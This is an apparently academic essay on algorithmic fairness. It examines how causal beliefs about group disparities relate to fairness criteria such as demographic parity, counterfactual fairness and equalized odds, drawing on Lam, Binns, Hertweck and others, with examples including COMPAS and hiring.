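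Lam then colours the graph black for unbiased, red for biased against the disadvantaged group, and blue for biased in its favour. Colour spreads along the arrows, so if the step from group to merit is red, the data, the decision and the outcome turn red too. Someone with an internal explanation of the gap leaves everything black, while someone with an external explanation colours the step from group to merit red.

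Both people draw the same arrows, because an arrow from G to W means only that group membership affects merit, whether through habits, schools or employers. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, warn against reading blame into such arrows, since an effect of gender or race does not make people of that gender or race accountable for it.

### Four positions and four accusations

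Lam places four policies on the political spectrum. The example of the employer whose records show 60 qualified applicants in Group A and 40 in Group B illustrates how they differ.

The right-wing policy is fairness through unawareness. The employer ignores group membership, so the causal diagram has no arrow from group (G) to decision (D). The employer hires based on the records, taking 60 from one group and 40 from the other. Lam's criterion for this policy is D ⊥ G | W, which means that people of equal merit (W) have the same chance of being hired whichever group they belong to.

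The left-wing policy is affirmative action, in which the employer uses group membership to make up for the bias in the records and hires 50 people from each group. The corresponding criterion is demographic parity, D ⊥ G.

Lam puts the lottery on the far left, in which the employer ignores the data and either hires at random or gives everybody the same answer. The criterion is D ⊥ G, W, so neither group nor merit affects anyone's chances. Lam sees this as an advantage for people who belong to several protected groups, because every combination of race, gender and religion has the same hiring rate.

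Lam puts "supremacism" on the far right. In this view, members of a dominant group believe that past favours have inflated the other group's record, and they use group membership to mark that record down. The criterion requires only that D depend on G.

Lam counts a policy as fair if group membership has zero total effect on the decision. Supporters of each policy calculate a total effect of zero, but people who disagree with them about the data calculate a nonzero effect and see discrimination.

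| Policy | Placing | Direct, indirect and total effect, according to supporters | What opponents see | Direct, indirect and total effect, according to opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Far left | 0, 0 (− and + cancel), 0 | "No" discrimination | 0, +, + |
| Affirmative action | Left | +, −, 0 | Reverse discrimination | +, 0, + |
| Unawareness | Right | 0, 0, 0 | Covert discrimination | 0, −, − |
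| Supremacism | Far right | −, +, 0 | Overt discrimination | −, 0, − |

A plus sign means an effect in favour of the disadvantaged group. Lam uses "no" discrimination ironically, for the complaint that a lottery favours the group with less merit because it treats everyone alike. Lam also matches these accusations to legal categories, and says that unawareness achieves individual fairness and affirmative action achieves group fairness. Binns disputes that these two kinds of fairness are really opposed.

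In every row the two sides agree on the direct effect, because whether a program uses group membership is a fact about the program. They disagree only about the indirect effect. Lam calls the entries "normative" effects, meaning that they reflect what each side considers wrong rather than what a statistician would measure. An employer who ignores group membership and hires 60 and 40 has a measured indirect effect of 20 points, but Lam enters a zero for supporters of unawareness because they see nothing wrong with that gap. Similarly, a lottery cuts the arrow from data to decision, so group membership cannot influence the result. Lam still enters a plus for its opponents, who object that Group B does better than its merit would earn.

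The signs therefore follow from each side's belief about the data and are not independent evidence for it. But two people who accuse each other of discrimination can still use the table to see that they disagree about one entry, and that inspecting the program's code will not settle the disagreement.

### When ignoring group membership treats equal merit equally

Unawareness leads to D ⊥ G | W only if the data depend on group through merit alone. Equally able applicants from different groups are then equally likely to have any given record, so a program that uses only the record gives them equal chances.

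Measurement bias can give qualified people unequal chances even if the employer never looks at anyone's group. If the test missed 20 of Group B's 60 qualified people, an employer who hires everyone recorded as qualified gives qualified people a 100% chance in Group A and a 67% chance in Group B. Proxies such as ZIP code have a similar effect. Lam avoids the problem by assuming that X contains only direct measures of merit, and addresses proxies in separate work on credit data.

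When the assumption fails, the right-wing criterion can require decision-makers to use group membership, which unawareness forbids. If a test takes ten points off every score in Group B, an employer has to know who belongs to Group B to add the points back and give equally able people equal chances. If merit is a yes or no, D ⊥ G | W is equalized odds with true qualification in place of the recorded outcome. So a conservative who believes in equal treatment for equal merit, and learns that a test is skewed in this way, has a reason to support a correction by group.

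Lam's colouring doesn't separate out this case, because the external explanation puts the bias in the step from group to merit, not in a separate arrow from group to data. Bias in that step corresponds to what Hertweck and colleagues call life's bias, such as the effect of bad schools. Lam therefore says that outcomes remain biased even after affirmative action has corrected the decisions, since merit still affects how people do later. If the test were at fault instead, the qualified people it missed should do as well as anyone once hired.

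### When affirmative action equalizes the groups

Affirmative action leads to D ⊥ G only if the correction exactly offsets the gap. If Group B scores 10 points lower on average, adding 5 points to its scores leaves part of the gap, and adding 15 reverses it. The employer therefore needs to know how large the gap is, and even a correction that equalizes the averages may not achieve D ⊥ G.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives a simple case in which the offset works. Let X = G + ε, where G is a number representing the protected attribute and ε is everything else about the person. A program that uses X − G uses only ε, which is unrelated to the group, so the direct and indirect effects of G cancel.

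This depends on group membership shifting everyone's X by the same amount. Suppose that after the correction both groups' scores follow bell curves with an average of 50 points, but the standard deviation is 10 in Group A and 20 in Group B. A cutoff of 70 then admits about 2% of Group A and 16% of Group B. To equalize the rates, the employer could also correct the spread or choose a separate cutoff for each group. Separate cutoffs produce equal rates whether or not the data were biased, so equal rates are not evidence that a bias has been corrected.

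A model can also treat groups unequally when its overall rates are equal. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalizes it on another, so that the two effects cancel. Ferrara tests for this by using a second model to predict people's group from how much each feature contributed to the decisions about them. If the predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. Lam's affirmative action would fail this test by design, since it gives group membership a weight of its own.

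Ferrara also links the criteria to political philosophy, but differently from Lam. Ferrara associates equal true positive rates with egalitarianism, and equal treatment with the liberal tradition of Robert Nozick and Milton Friedman, who both favoured free markets and a small state. But machine learning researchers have often translated equal treatment into demographic parity, so a criterion that Lam places on the left has also been used to express an idea from the free-market right. Ferrara seems right that this translation is a mistake, but because it is common, a researcher's use of demographic parity is weak evidence of their politics.

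### The two extremes

Lam derives the two extreme positions from what the model allows, not from evidence about what people on the far left or far right believe. In the model, a program can drop the data altogether or use group membership against the disadvantaged group.

The lottery is an odd marker for the far left because it also satisfies the right-wing criterion, D ⊥ G | W. If merit is binary and differs between the groups, the lottery is essentially the only rule that satisfies both sides' criteria. This is because D ⊥ G | W is then equalized odds for true merit, which is compatible with demographic parity only if the groups are equal in merit or decisions do not depend on merit.

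Supporters' accounts of supremacism and affirmative action mirror each other, since a direct and an indirect effect cancel in both. Yet Lam concludes that D is independent of G under affirmative action but depends on G under supremacism. Lam seems to accept the supporters' view of the data for affirmative action and the opponents' view for supremacism. The criterion for supremacism also doesn't specify which group gains, so an affirmative action program that overcorrects would meet it too. Lam suggests that supremacism could explain why managers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment preferred applicants with white-sounding names. But that experiment compared responses to résumés, and those responses don't show whether managers thought that Black applicants' records were inflated.

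*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 participants in total, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants read about an algorithm that favoured historically marginalized groups among similar candidates, one that favoured historically privileged groups, or one that treated everyone equally. People of all political leanings approved of equal treatment and condemned the algorithm that favoured privileged groups. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated the algorithm that favoured marginalized groups as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as badly as the one that favoured privileged groups. In the bail experiment, participants divided by race instead of politics.

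The hiring result fits Lam's two central positions fairly well, except that liberals approved of both policies. It does not support the idea that supremacism is a stronger form of ordinary conservatism, though it provides little evidence about the far right itself.

### Deciding which paths are fair

Other researchers have based fairness criteria on causal graphs without assigning them to a party. *Counterfactual fairness* is the best known. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For a member of Group A with data x,

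P(D_A = d | X = x, G = A) = P(D_B = d | X = x, G = A)

where D_A is the decision the person would get as a member of Group A, and D_B the decision as a member of Group B. To check this, one first estimates from the data what the person is like apart from their group. One then changes the group in the graph, recalculates everything that depends on it, and compares the decisions.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer who charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else, so an insurer who ignores race overcharges them. Taking race into account lets the insurer separate the part of the preference that comes from group membership from the part that comes from aggressiveness, and charge only for the latter. Someone with an internal explanation of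 most group gaps could accept this correction, because the data here are plainly misleading.

The method is more contentious when the groups differ in the outcome itself. Kusner and colleagues used survey data on 21,790 US law students to predict their first-year grades. They assumed that race and sex had biased the students' earlier grades, entrance exam scores and first-year grades. The typical prediction error was 0.873 for a model that used all the information, 0.894 for one without race and sex, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models. The loss of accuracy looks small, but it was measured against first-year grades, which the researchers consider biased. They concede that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable.

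Counterfactual fairness in this basic form rules out every path from group to decision, so it comes closest to Lam's left-wing position. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are nearly equivalent. Silva, who co-wrote the original proposal, accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest graphs but denies the converse.

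Silva's counterexample is a program that scores people by how far they are above or below their own group's average, relative to the group's spread. If scores follow bell curves, both groups have the same distribution after this adjustment, so demographic parity holds. But counterfactual fairness also requires that a person who ranks high in Group B would have ranked equally high in Group A. No one can establish this from the data, because each person appears in only one group. Lam describes affirmative action as giving applicants the result they would have had as members of another group, then writes the criterion as D ⊥ G. Silva's example shows that an employer can meet this criterion without giving individual applicants that result.

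*Path-specific* criteria let the user object to some paths and accept others. The criterion in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa, 2018) requires that the decision would have been the same had the person's group been different along the unfair paths only. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019) illustrates the choice with a college where women apply more often to certain departments.

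Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a college. One department admits 60% of its applicants and another 30%, regardless of gender. If 80 men and 20 women apply to the first, and 20 men and 80 women to the second, the college admits 54 men and 36 women. Gender affects admission only through choice of department. One dean thinks the applicants chose freely and considers this path fair. Another thinks teachers steered girls away from the first department, considers the path unfair, and wants to admit 45 men and 45 women. Research might settle whether teachers did this. Even then, as Chiappa and Isaac point out, the path could be fair with respect to the college's responsibility and unfair with respect to society's.

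Chiappa and Isaac show how labelling paths as fair or unfair leads to the familiar criteria. If every path is unfair, demographic parity is appropriate, because it removes all influence of the protected attribute. If every path is fair, equal error rates or calibration are appropriate. If even one path is unfair, neither equal error rates nor calibration is appropriate, because a program that perfectly copied the unfair outcomes would satisfy both. They think this is the case with COMPAS, because policing introduces bias into arrest records. On this view, the criteria that ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing over were both wrong for the data.

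Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, turn the labels into a procedure. They borrow the legal term *business necessity* for differences that a decision-maker may use because they are relevant to the task. The user decides which kinds of effect of the protected attribute fall under business necessity. Effects that don't must be absent from the prediction, and effects that do must be equal in the prediction and the actual outcome. The result is demographic parity when nothing falls under business necessity and predictive parity when everything does, with many possibilities in between. For yes-or-no decisions, *Mind the Gap* (2024) also distinguishes letting a score reflect an effect from letting the cutoff add to it as well.

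Plečko and Bareinboim apply the procedure to COMPAS, assuming a hypothetical court that allows differences due to age and sex but no others. The table gives their estimates, in percentage points, of how much each kind of effect adds to the gap between non-white and white defendants.

| Path from race | Gap in recorded reoffending | Gap in COMPAS predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | about 0 | 6.0 |
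| Through past offences and the current charge | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Associated with age and sex | 3.2 | 3.8 |

COMPAS fails on the first two rows, where the court requires zero. A court that regarded criminal history as a legitimate consideration would instead have compared 7.7 with 5.1. Plečko and Bareinboim describe their choice of permitted effects as arbitrary. They expect social consensus and the law to determine it in practice, but there is no consensus in the dispute that Lam describes.

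COMPAS does not use race, so the direct effect of six points presumably runs through information that the graph leaves out, such as other answers in the program's long questionnaire. Traag and Waltman explain that when a researcher adds a mediator to a graph, an effect that looked direct becomes indirect, while the total effect stays the same. Lam's distinction between policies with and without a direct effect therefore depends partly on how detailed the graph is.

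Traag and Waltman define bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and they hold that data cannot determine whether an effect is justified. The answer can also vary by topic. If gender affects people's taste for thrills, and therefore who goes bungee jumping, accurate predictions of who will jump violate demographic parity, but few people on the left would object to them. People can attribute pay gaps to external causes without considering every effect of gender unfair.

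A fairness criterion that sounds moderate can also have drastic consequences. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) imagine a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both real preparation and access to test coaching. The college accepts race's influence on admission through preparation but considers its influence through coaching unfair. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that a common version of path-specific fairness then forces the college to give everyone the same chance of admission.

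The argument starts with the applicant who has the best chance, say 40%. The criterion requires this applicant's average chance, over all the scores they might have had as a member of the other group, to be 40% too. Since nobody has a better chance than 40%, each of those scores must carry a 40% chance. If the applicant could have had any score, everyone in the other group has a 40% chance. The same reasoning in reverse shows that everyone in the first group also has a 40% chance.

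The college started with a worry about test coaching and ended up with the lottery that Lam places on the far left. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, Nilforoshan and colleagues found that another policy would admit more students from the disadvantaged group and produce more graduates. They note that the college could avoid the lottery if race changed everyone's score by the same number of points. It could then meet the criterion with cutoffs that differ by that number, which is close to Lam's affirmative action. They think such a uniform effect would be rare.

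## Why a belief about causes does not settle the criterion

Suppose an employer believes that the 60/40 gap in the hiring example exists because people in Group A studied harder. Lam expects this employer to ignore group membership. Yeom and Tschantz pair trust in the records with equalized odds, and Binns pairs a belief in personal choice with calibration. When base rates differ, an employer generally can't meet all three criteria. If the employer instead blames social structures and thinks the groups are equally able, all three accounts lead to demographic parity.

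Binns links equal error rates to one belief about the causes of disparities, and Yeom and Tschantz link them to the opposite belief. Discussing the COMPAS dispute, Binns associates equal false positive rates with a suspicion of structural bias, and calibration with the view that the disparities are benign. A calibrated score passes the recorded gap on to the predictions, which suits people who see nothing wrong with the gap. Yeom and Tschantz, by contrast, look for a criterion that limits the gap in decisions. Predictive parity, the closest relative of calibration for yes-or-no decisions, does not limit it.

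Their pairing seems sounder when the records are in doubt. If police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same crime, a white defendant whom COMPAS labels high-risk and who reoffends without getting caught counts as a false positive. A court that distrusts arrest records for this reason should also distrust error rates calculated from them. But a court that trusts the records may not prefer equalized odds either. Yeom and Tschantz cite Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, who argue that the best rule applies a cutoff to predicted risk, and such a rule generally produces unequal error rates. The three accounts on the internal side therefore have in common only that they allow decisions to reflect the recorded gap.

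### Individual and group measures

Lam ties individual fairness to the right and group fairness to the left. Binns argues that either kind of measure can express either belief:

| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare people on their raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Compare people on scores adjusted for their group | Demographic parity |

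Suppose a college concludes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points. It can treat an applicant from that group who scored 1,500 as similar to an applicant from the other group who scored 1,600, and then give similar applicants similar decisions. This is individual fairness, but it corrects for an external cause. A college that attributes the gap to personal choices can compare raw scores or use calibration, a group measure that allows lower predictions for a group with a lower graduation rate.

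An adjustment need not refer to a protected group. Binns gives the example of two people with the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in a second language and may therefore be more capable. Whoever defines similarity has to decide whether to take the language difference into account.

Some people favour individual fairness because they want each applicant judged on their own circumstances rather than by generalizing from others. German lawyers call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. Binns points out that no predictive program provides it, since two applicants with the same features get the same prediction however different their lives have been. Someone who holds this ideal has a reason to keep the program out of the decision.

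So a belief about causes may still predict whether someone wants to correct for a gap, but not whether they will use an individual or a group measure to do it. The table's row labels also include moral judgements. "Personal choices" implies that people are responsible for the gap, and "unjust structures" implies that somebody has wronged them. The table has no row for an external cause that wrongs nobody, or for an internal trait that nobody chose.

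Binns gives the example of a bank whose records show that men have repaid loans more often than women. One possible reason is that clerks gave men more time to pay. Another is that women are more often single parents, with expenses that are hard to predict. Both causes are external, but they give the bank different problems. In the first case, the records make women who are as reliable as men look less reliable. In the second, single parenthood can make it harder to repay, and a bank that ignores this will have more defaults.

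### When an unequal upbringing calls for parity

Hertweck and colleagues classify the lenient clerks as measurement bias and single parenthood as life's bias. They also split We're All Equal into two assumptions, using a distinction between potential and ability adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. One assumption is that groups have equal potential at birth, and the other is that they have equal ability when they reach the employer or bank.

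Hertweck and colleagues then try out several rules for when to require demographic parity. Each rule is meant to imply that parity is right when its conditions hold and wrong when they don't. The narrowest, which they reconstruct from Friedler and colleagues, requires parity if and only if the measurement is biased and the groups are equal in ability. It covers the case of the lenient clerks but not that of single parenthood. Hertweck and colleagues object that the rule's justification is purely mathematical, although terms such as "fairness" and "non-discrimination" make it sound moral.

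To find a moral reason, Hertweck and colleagues consider responsibility. Applicants have no control over a test's bias, so it is unfair for them to be disadvantaged by it. But children have no control over the circumstances they grow up in, so the same reason seems to apply to life's bias. This suggests a broader rule, which requires parity if and only if the groups are equal in potential and there is either measurement bias or life's bias.

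The broader rule goes too far, because their definition of life's bias includes the effects of people's own choices. Someone who practised less may have less ability without having suffered an injustice. They therefore restrict the rule to unjust life's bias. The table applies the three rules to the 60/40 gap, assuming the groups were equal at birth.

| Cause of the gap | Narrow rule: biased measurement, equal ability | Broad rule: equal potential, either bias | Restricted rule: equal potential, biased measurement or unjust life's bias |
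|---|---|---|---|
| A flawed test | Parity | Parity | Parity |
| Bad schools, because of discrimination | No parity | Parity | Parity |
| Parents' habits, such as reading to children | No parity | Parity | Depends on whether the effect is unjust |
| Choices for which people are fully responsible | No parity | Parity | No parity |

Hertweck and colleagues add an argument from merit that applies only to measurement bias. If two people contribute equally but a biased measure shows one contributing more, the other gets less than they deserve. This objection does not apply to an accurate measure. So someone who cares about merit above all has a reason to correct for a flawed test but not for bad schools, even if they think both have held Group B back. An external explanation therefore supports parity most directly when the measurement is at fault, because an explanation based on upbringing supports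 it only when combined with a further judgement about justice.

### Theories of justice

The bedtime-story case shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose everyone agrees that the two groups had equal potential, that the records are accurate, and that the gap arose because Group A parents read to their children more often.

Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when people are not responsible for them. Children don't choose their parents, so luck egalitarians would consider the gap unjust, and under the restricted rule the employer should equalize hiring rates. Others think parents may favour their own children in ways such as reading to them. Hertweck and colleagues cite the philosopher Andrew Mason's view that the effects of bedtime stories are never unjust. On this view, the effects are not unjust even if reading is more common in one culture than in another, so the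 employer has no reason to equalize anything.

Rawls would accept inequalities that reflect people's talents and motivation, on two conditions. Social class at birth must not influence the inequalities, and the institutions that produce them must give the worst-off the best possible prospects. A Rawlsian would therefore want to know whether reading habits vary with class. If they do, the gap fails the first condition. If they vary with culture but not class, it is less clear whether the gap meets Rawls's conditions.

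The theories also disagree about internal causes. Luck egalitarians regard inborn talent as undeserved and want the government to compensate for differences in it as far as it can, while Rawls would let talented people earn more if this benefits the worst off. Hertweck and colleagues describe a genetic disease that is more common in one population because of who its founders were. The cause is internal, but luck egalitarians would still approve of treating the groups unequally by spending more on screening and treatment for that population, since nobody is responsible for their genes.

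The fact that people chose freely doesn't always settle whether the resulting disadvantage is fair. Binns cites critics of luck egalitarianism who think that people who freely give up a lucrative career to help others should not end up much worse off for it.

Hertweck and colleagues also see a problem with explaining group gaps by choice. If two groups start with equal potential but many more members of one choose to study less, something must be influencing their choices, and individuals can hardly be responsible for belonging to the group it influences. A luck egalitarian persuaded by this argument will regard most gaps between equally talented groups as unjust, even if they come from culture, but someone who accepts that families and cultures may pass on different habits will not.

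These theories often agree in practice. Hertweck and colleagues think present-day US society is arguably very unjust by both luck egalitarian and Rawlsian standards. Believing that a gap comes from plain discrimination nearly settles whether it is unjust, but believing that it comes from family or culture, as Sowell often does, leaves that question much more open.

### Two counterexamples

Hertweck and colleagues then reject the restricted rule as well. They give one case in which an unjust cause does not call for parity and another in which parity seems right without any injustice. Neither case involves biased measurement.

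The first concerns a severe congenital disorder that causes pain and shortens life. Every fetus starts with the same risk, but pollution raises it, and discrimination has left mothers in the "green" group too poor to move away from chemical factories. A therapy during pregnancy cures the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, perhaps one a month. A program predicts perfectly which fetuses need the therapy.

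Suppose there are 1,000 pregnancies in each group, and 20 green and 10 orange fetuses will develop the disorder. The program selects exactly those 30, which violates demographic parity. Selecting ten in each group would leave ten green children with the disorder, and selecting 20 in each would needlessly give ten orange children migraines. No one has any reason to prefer a different decision about themselves, so any departure from the accurate program would harm someone and help nobody. Hertweck and colleagues stress that this is a stronger objection to parity than the usual utilitarian one, which allows some people to lose so that others can gain more.

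One may object that the therapy is a strange benefit, since most people are better off without it. Hertweck and colleagues reply that a place at too demanding a university can also harm a student, and that parole may not benefit a prisoner who then reoffends and returns with a worse record. This seems right, but an applicant who would do a job badly may still want the salary, and a job given to one person is not available to another. The therapy case disproves the general rule but does not show that parity is wrong in hiring.

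In the other case, rescue drones search for people after a flood. The orange group lives mostly in a dense city and the green group mostly in the suburbs. A drone is more likely to save someone in the city, so a program that maximizes rescues sends most drones there. An orange person may then be ten times as likely to survive as a green one. Hertweck and colleagues suppose that the groups live apart only because of a mild, innate preference for neighbours like themselves. They still think fairness calls for equal chances of rescue, because everyone equally deserves to be saved.

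They admit that this example is weaker. More people would die under parity, so they recommend a compromise between equal chances and the number saved. A utilitarian would reject even this compromise. But people who share their intuition support parity because of what is at stake, and learning why the groups live where they do would not change their minds.

### One cause, two kinds of evidence

People with the same explanation can also disagree about points other than parity. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare two programs used to decide where to send police. One predicts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to find suspects after someone reports a violent crime. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more stops, searches and shootings. Conservatives can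 say that both programs send officers where crime occurs, and progressives can say that segregation and disinvestment explain why crime is concentrated in these neighbourhoods.

Loi, who also worked on the counterexamples above, and his co-authors accept the progressive explanation but consider the predictive program less fair than the cameras. They argue that the standard criteria don't explain this judgement, because both programs produce unequal error rates and both are sensitive to race. Requiring stronger evidence before sending a patrol on the basis of historical records could equalize the two programs' false positive rates, but the predictive program would still seem worse.

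Loi and colleagues' own explanation is a test of whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. Camera footage of a robbery passes, because a camera would still record a robbery in a just society. Past crime in a poor neighbourhood fails, because they think crime would be more evenly distributed without segregation, which would make past crime there much less useful for predicting future crime. Records of pickpocketing at a busy station pass, because crowds attract pickpockets in a just society too. Loi and colleagues recommend more caution about punishing people or restricting their liberty on the basis of evidence that fails the test.

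The same test would separate two ways of screening job applicants. ZIP code may predict performance only because of segregation, whereas a sample of the applicant's work would help predict it anywhere. An employer could blame bad schools for Group B's weaker work samples and still regard the samples as fair evidence.

The test relies heavily on intuition, and Loi and colleagues concede that it is hard to say exactly how, or even whether, the two programs differ in fairness. It also reopens the dispute about causes, because anyone who applies it has to judge what crime would look like without segregation. On this account, the external explanation is still a reason to distrust certain kinds of evidence, but it is not a reason to adopt demographic parity.

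### Who should repair an injustice

Even if everyone agrees that bad schools caused the gap and that this was unjust, it does not follow that the employer must make up for it. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that fairness research usually tries to establish whether there is discrimination, but not who discriminated or what the current decision-maker should do about it. If race affects schooling and schooling affects hiring, a causal graph can show both effects without implying that the employer is responsible for either.

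Fazelpour and Lipton trace the problem to a method that political philosophers call *ideal theory*. An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just society and then recommends whatever brings the real one closer to it. Similarly, a researcher may assume that groups would have equal outcomes in a just world and adjust a program until they do. The method can equally support the opposite policy. A just society would ignore race, so one might conclude that colleges should stop considering it now. Fazelpour and Lipton cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who objects that ignoring race today may not bring about such a society. Anderson would start with an actual injustice, find its causes, and then work out who can and should change them.

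Looking only at the size of a gap can mislead. East Asian students are overrepresented at US colleges relative to white students despite a history of discrimination against them, while Black students are underrepresented because of such a history. Both gaps violate demographic parity, but Fazelpour and Lipton think it would be naive to respond to them in the same way.

Enforcing parity can also harm some of the people it should help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment with real data on admissions to a graduate programme in computer science. The researchers trained a model to admit men and women at equal rates without using gender directly. It reached parity by favouring applicants whose interests were common among women, such as human-computer interaction, over those with interests more common among men, such as machine learning. This put women who applied to work on machine learning,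 where women were most underrepresented, at a disadvantage. The result is a stronger objection to combining parity with unawareness than to parity itself, because a college that openly took gender into account would not have needed to use applicants' interests as a stand-in for it.

Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, discusses a case in which responsibility is especially hard to assign. In 2016 Amazon used a data-driven system to choose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Amazon said it had considered efficiency and cost. Narayanan suspects that the system picked up the effects of segregation and unequal incomes, and calls the result unjust because it perpetuates those inequalities. But he doubts that scholars can determine how much of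 the country's past injustice Amazon should remedy. He thinks this should be decided through democratic politics, and that a criterion the public dislikes will meet fierce resistance however well philosophers defend it.

Changing the hiring rule is only one way to respond to an unjust cause. The employer could recruit more widely in Group B or pay for training, and the government could improve the schools. Narayanan notes that outreach can make hiring fairer without changing the program. Someone who firmly holds an external explanation could therefore support all of these measures and leave the hiring rule alone.

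But an employer can't always leave the problem to the schools. Fazelpour and Lipton criticize ideal theorists for assuming that nearly everyone does what justice requires, an assumption that is of little use when others neglect their duties. If the government has failed to improve the schools for decades, the employer may be the only one able to help this year's applicants. Narayanan reports a similar argument from fairness researchers, who say that marginalized communities have waited long enough. Blaming the schools therefore gives somebody, sometimes the employer, a reason to act, but it doesn't settle whether the employer should respond with demographic parity.

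### Critics who find parity too narrow

Some of the people who most fully attribute group disparities to external causes have little enthusiasm for demographic parity. Many of them draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whom Loi and colleagues quote as defining structural injustice as social processes that place whole groups "under systematic threat of domination or deprivation". One employer's hiring rates are a small part of these processes.

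*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of programs that schools buy to identify struggling students, objects that fairness metrics treat race and similar attributes as fixed labels instead of as products of institutions and relationships. Breaking results down by group does not reveal how a school's choice of data and outcomes reflects social hierarchy. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), also about education, quotes a similar criticism by Alex Hanna and colleagues. The formula for demographic parity is the same whichever group is dominant, so it does not represent one group's power over another.

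Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, gives the example of intersectionality, a concept Black feminists and legal scholars developed to describe how systems of oppression combine, for instance against Black women. Fairness researchers often reduce it to demographic parity for every combination of race and gender. They then worry about how to compute parity for so many subgroups and stop discussing the oppression.

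Some work on structural injustice still tries to measure it. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) defines structural injustice as a deviation from the distribution that a theory of justice calls for and uses group criteria to look for such deviations. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) proposes measuring the social conditions behind group disparities instead of relying on group labels alone.

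Narayanan objects to the whole focus on disparities. Even if ProPublica had found no racial difference in COMPAS's errors, it would still be questionable to lock people up for crimes they have not committed. Similarly, a hiring tool might select equally from every group and still be worthless. When journalists tested Retorio, which rates applicants from video recordings, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf in the background. Narayanan adds that employers mostly use such tools for poorly paid jobs, such as retail and call-centre work, and that no fairness metric captures this because each is applied to one system at a time.

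These are good reasons not to treat parity as proof that a system is just. They are weaker reasons not to measure parity, since a worthless test is worse if it also disadvantages women. Narayanan credits public scrutiny of bias with some successes, including Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased résumé screener. He also says the common claim that small improvements delay larger reforms is hard to test.

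Lam's left-wing position is therefore only one that people who blame social structures can take. It suits someone who thinks an employer can make a decision fair by correcting the program. Someone who thinks the employer should not use the program at all, or that the real problem is low pay, may see demographic parity as a distraction.

### Colour-blindness and equal treatment

Watson-Daniels also criticizes the other side of the mapping, using the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's account of colour-blind racism. Bonilla-Silva describes four ways in which people make racial inequality seem reasonable without expressing hostility. In *abstract liberalism*, they appeal to equal opportunity and individual choice but leave out who had opportunities in the past. In *naturalization*, they present segregation as something that just happens. In *cultural racism*, they attribute inequality to a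 minority's supposedly inferior culture. In *minimization*, they accept that discrimination exists but deny that it still matters much.

On this account, unawareness and the internal explanation support each other even without racist intent. If culture explains the gap and discrimination is mostly over, ignoring race looks neutral. Watson-Daniels sees the same pattern in research, and expects researchers to move from asking how to keep a healthcare program from discriminating against Black patients to asking whether race-aware programs are unfair to white patients.

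The charge may explain why some people find unawareness attractive, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Whether culture contributes to a particular gap is a factual question, and calling an answer ideological doesn't settle it. Some explanations on Sowell's list, such as differences in average age, don't imply that any culture is inferior. Watson-Daniels also distinguishes unconsciously disregarding race from deliberately keeping it out of a procedure, and leaves open whether keeping it out might sometimes be the right goal.

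People who want race kept out of the procedure can defend that view without denying that past injustice caused the disparity. They can say that an employer owes it to all applicants to judge them by the same standard, on what they can do now. A man who loses an interview to a woman with similar qualifications did not create the inequality the employer is trying to correct. Yeom and Tschantz mention *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had unlawfully discriminated by discarding the results of a genuine, job-related test because of a racial gap in the scores. A person who did well on such a test can feel wronged whatever caused the gap.

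Binns answers first that Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike doesn't specify which cases are alike. An employer who gives extra credit for good results from a bad school also follows this principle, but with a different idea of which cases are alike. Binns's second answer is that applicants who lose out because of an adjustment can't complain on the basis of their raw scores unless they reject We're All Equal, the assumption behind the adjustment.

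Hertweck and colleagues distinguish gaps in ability from errors in measuring it, and that second answer works only for the errors. If the test was flawed, the man was never better qualified than the woman who got the interview, so he has lost nothing he deserved. If bad schools caused a real gap in ability, he can accept that history and still say that he would do the job better today. The employer then needs a moral argument, such as the luck egalitarian one that part of the man's advantage came from schools he did nothing to earn. People who believe in equal treatment will not accept that argument, and more evidence about the schools won't change their minds.

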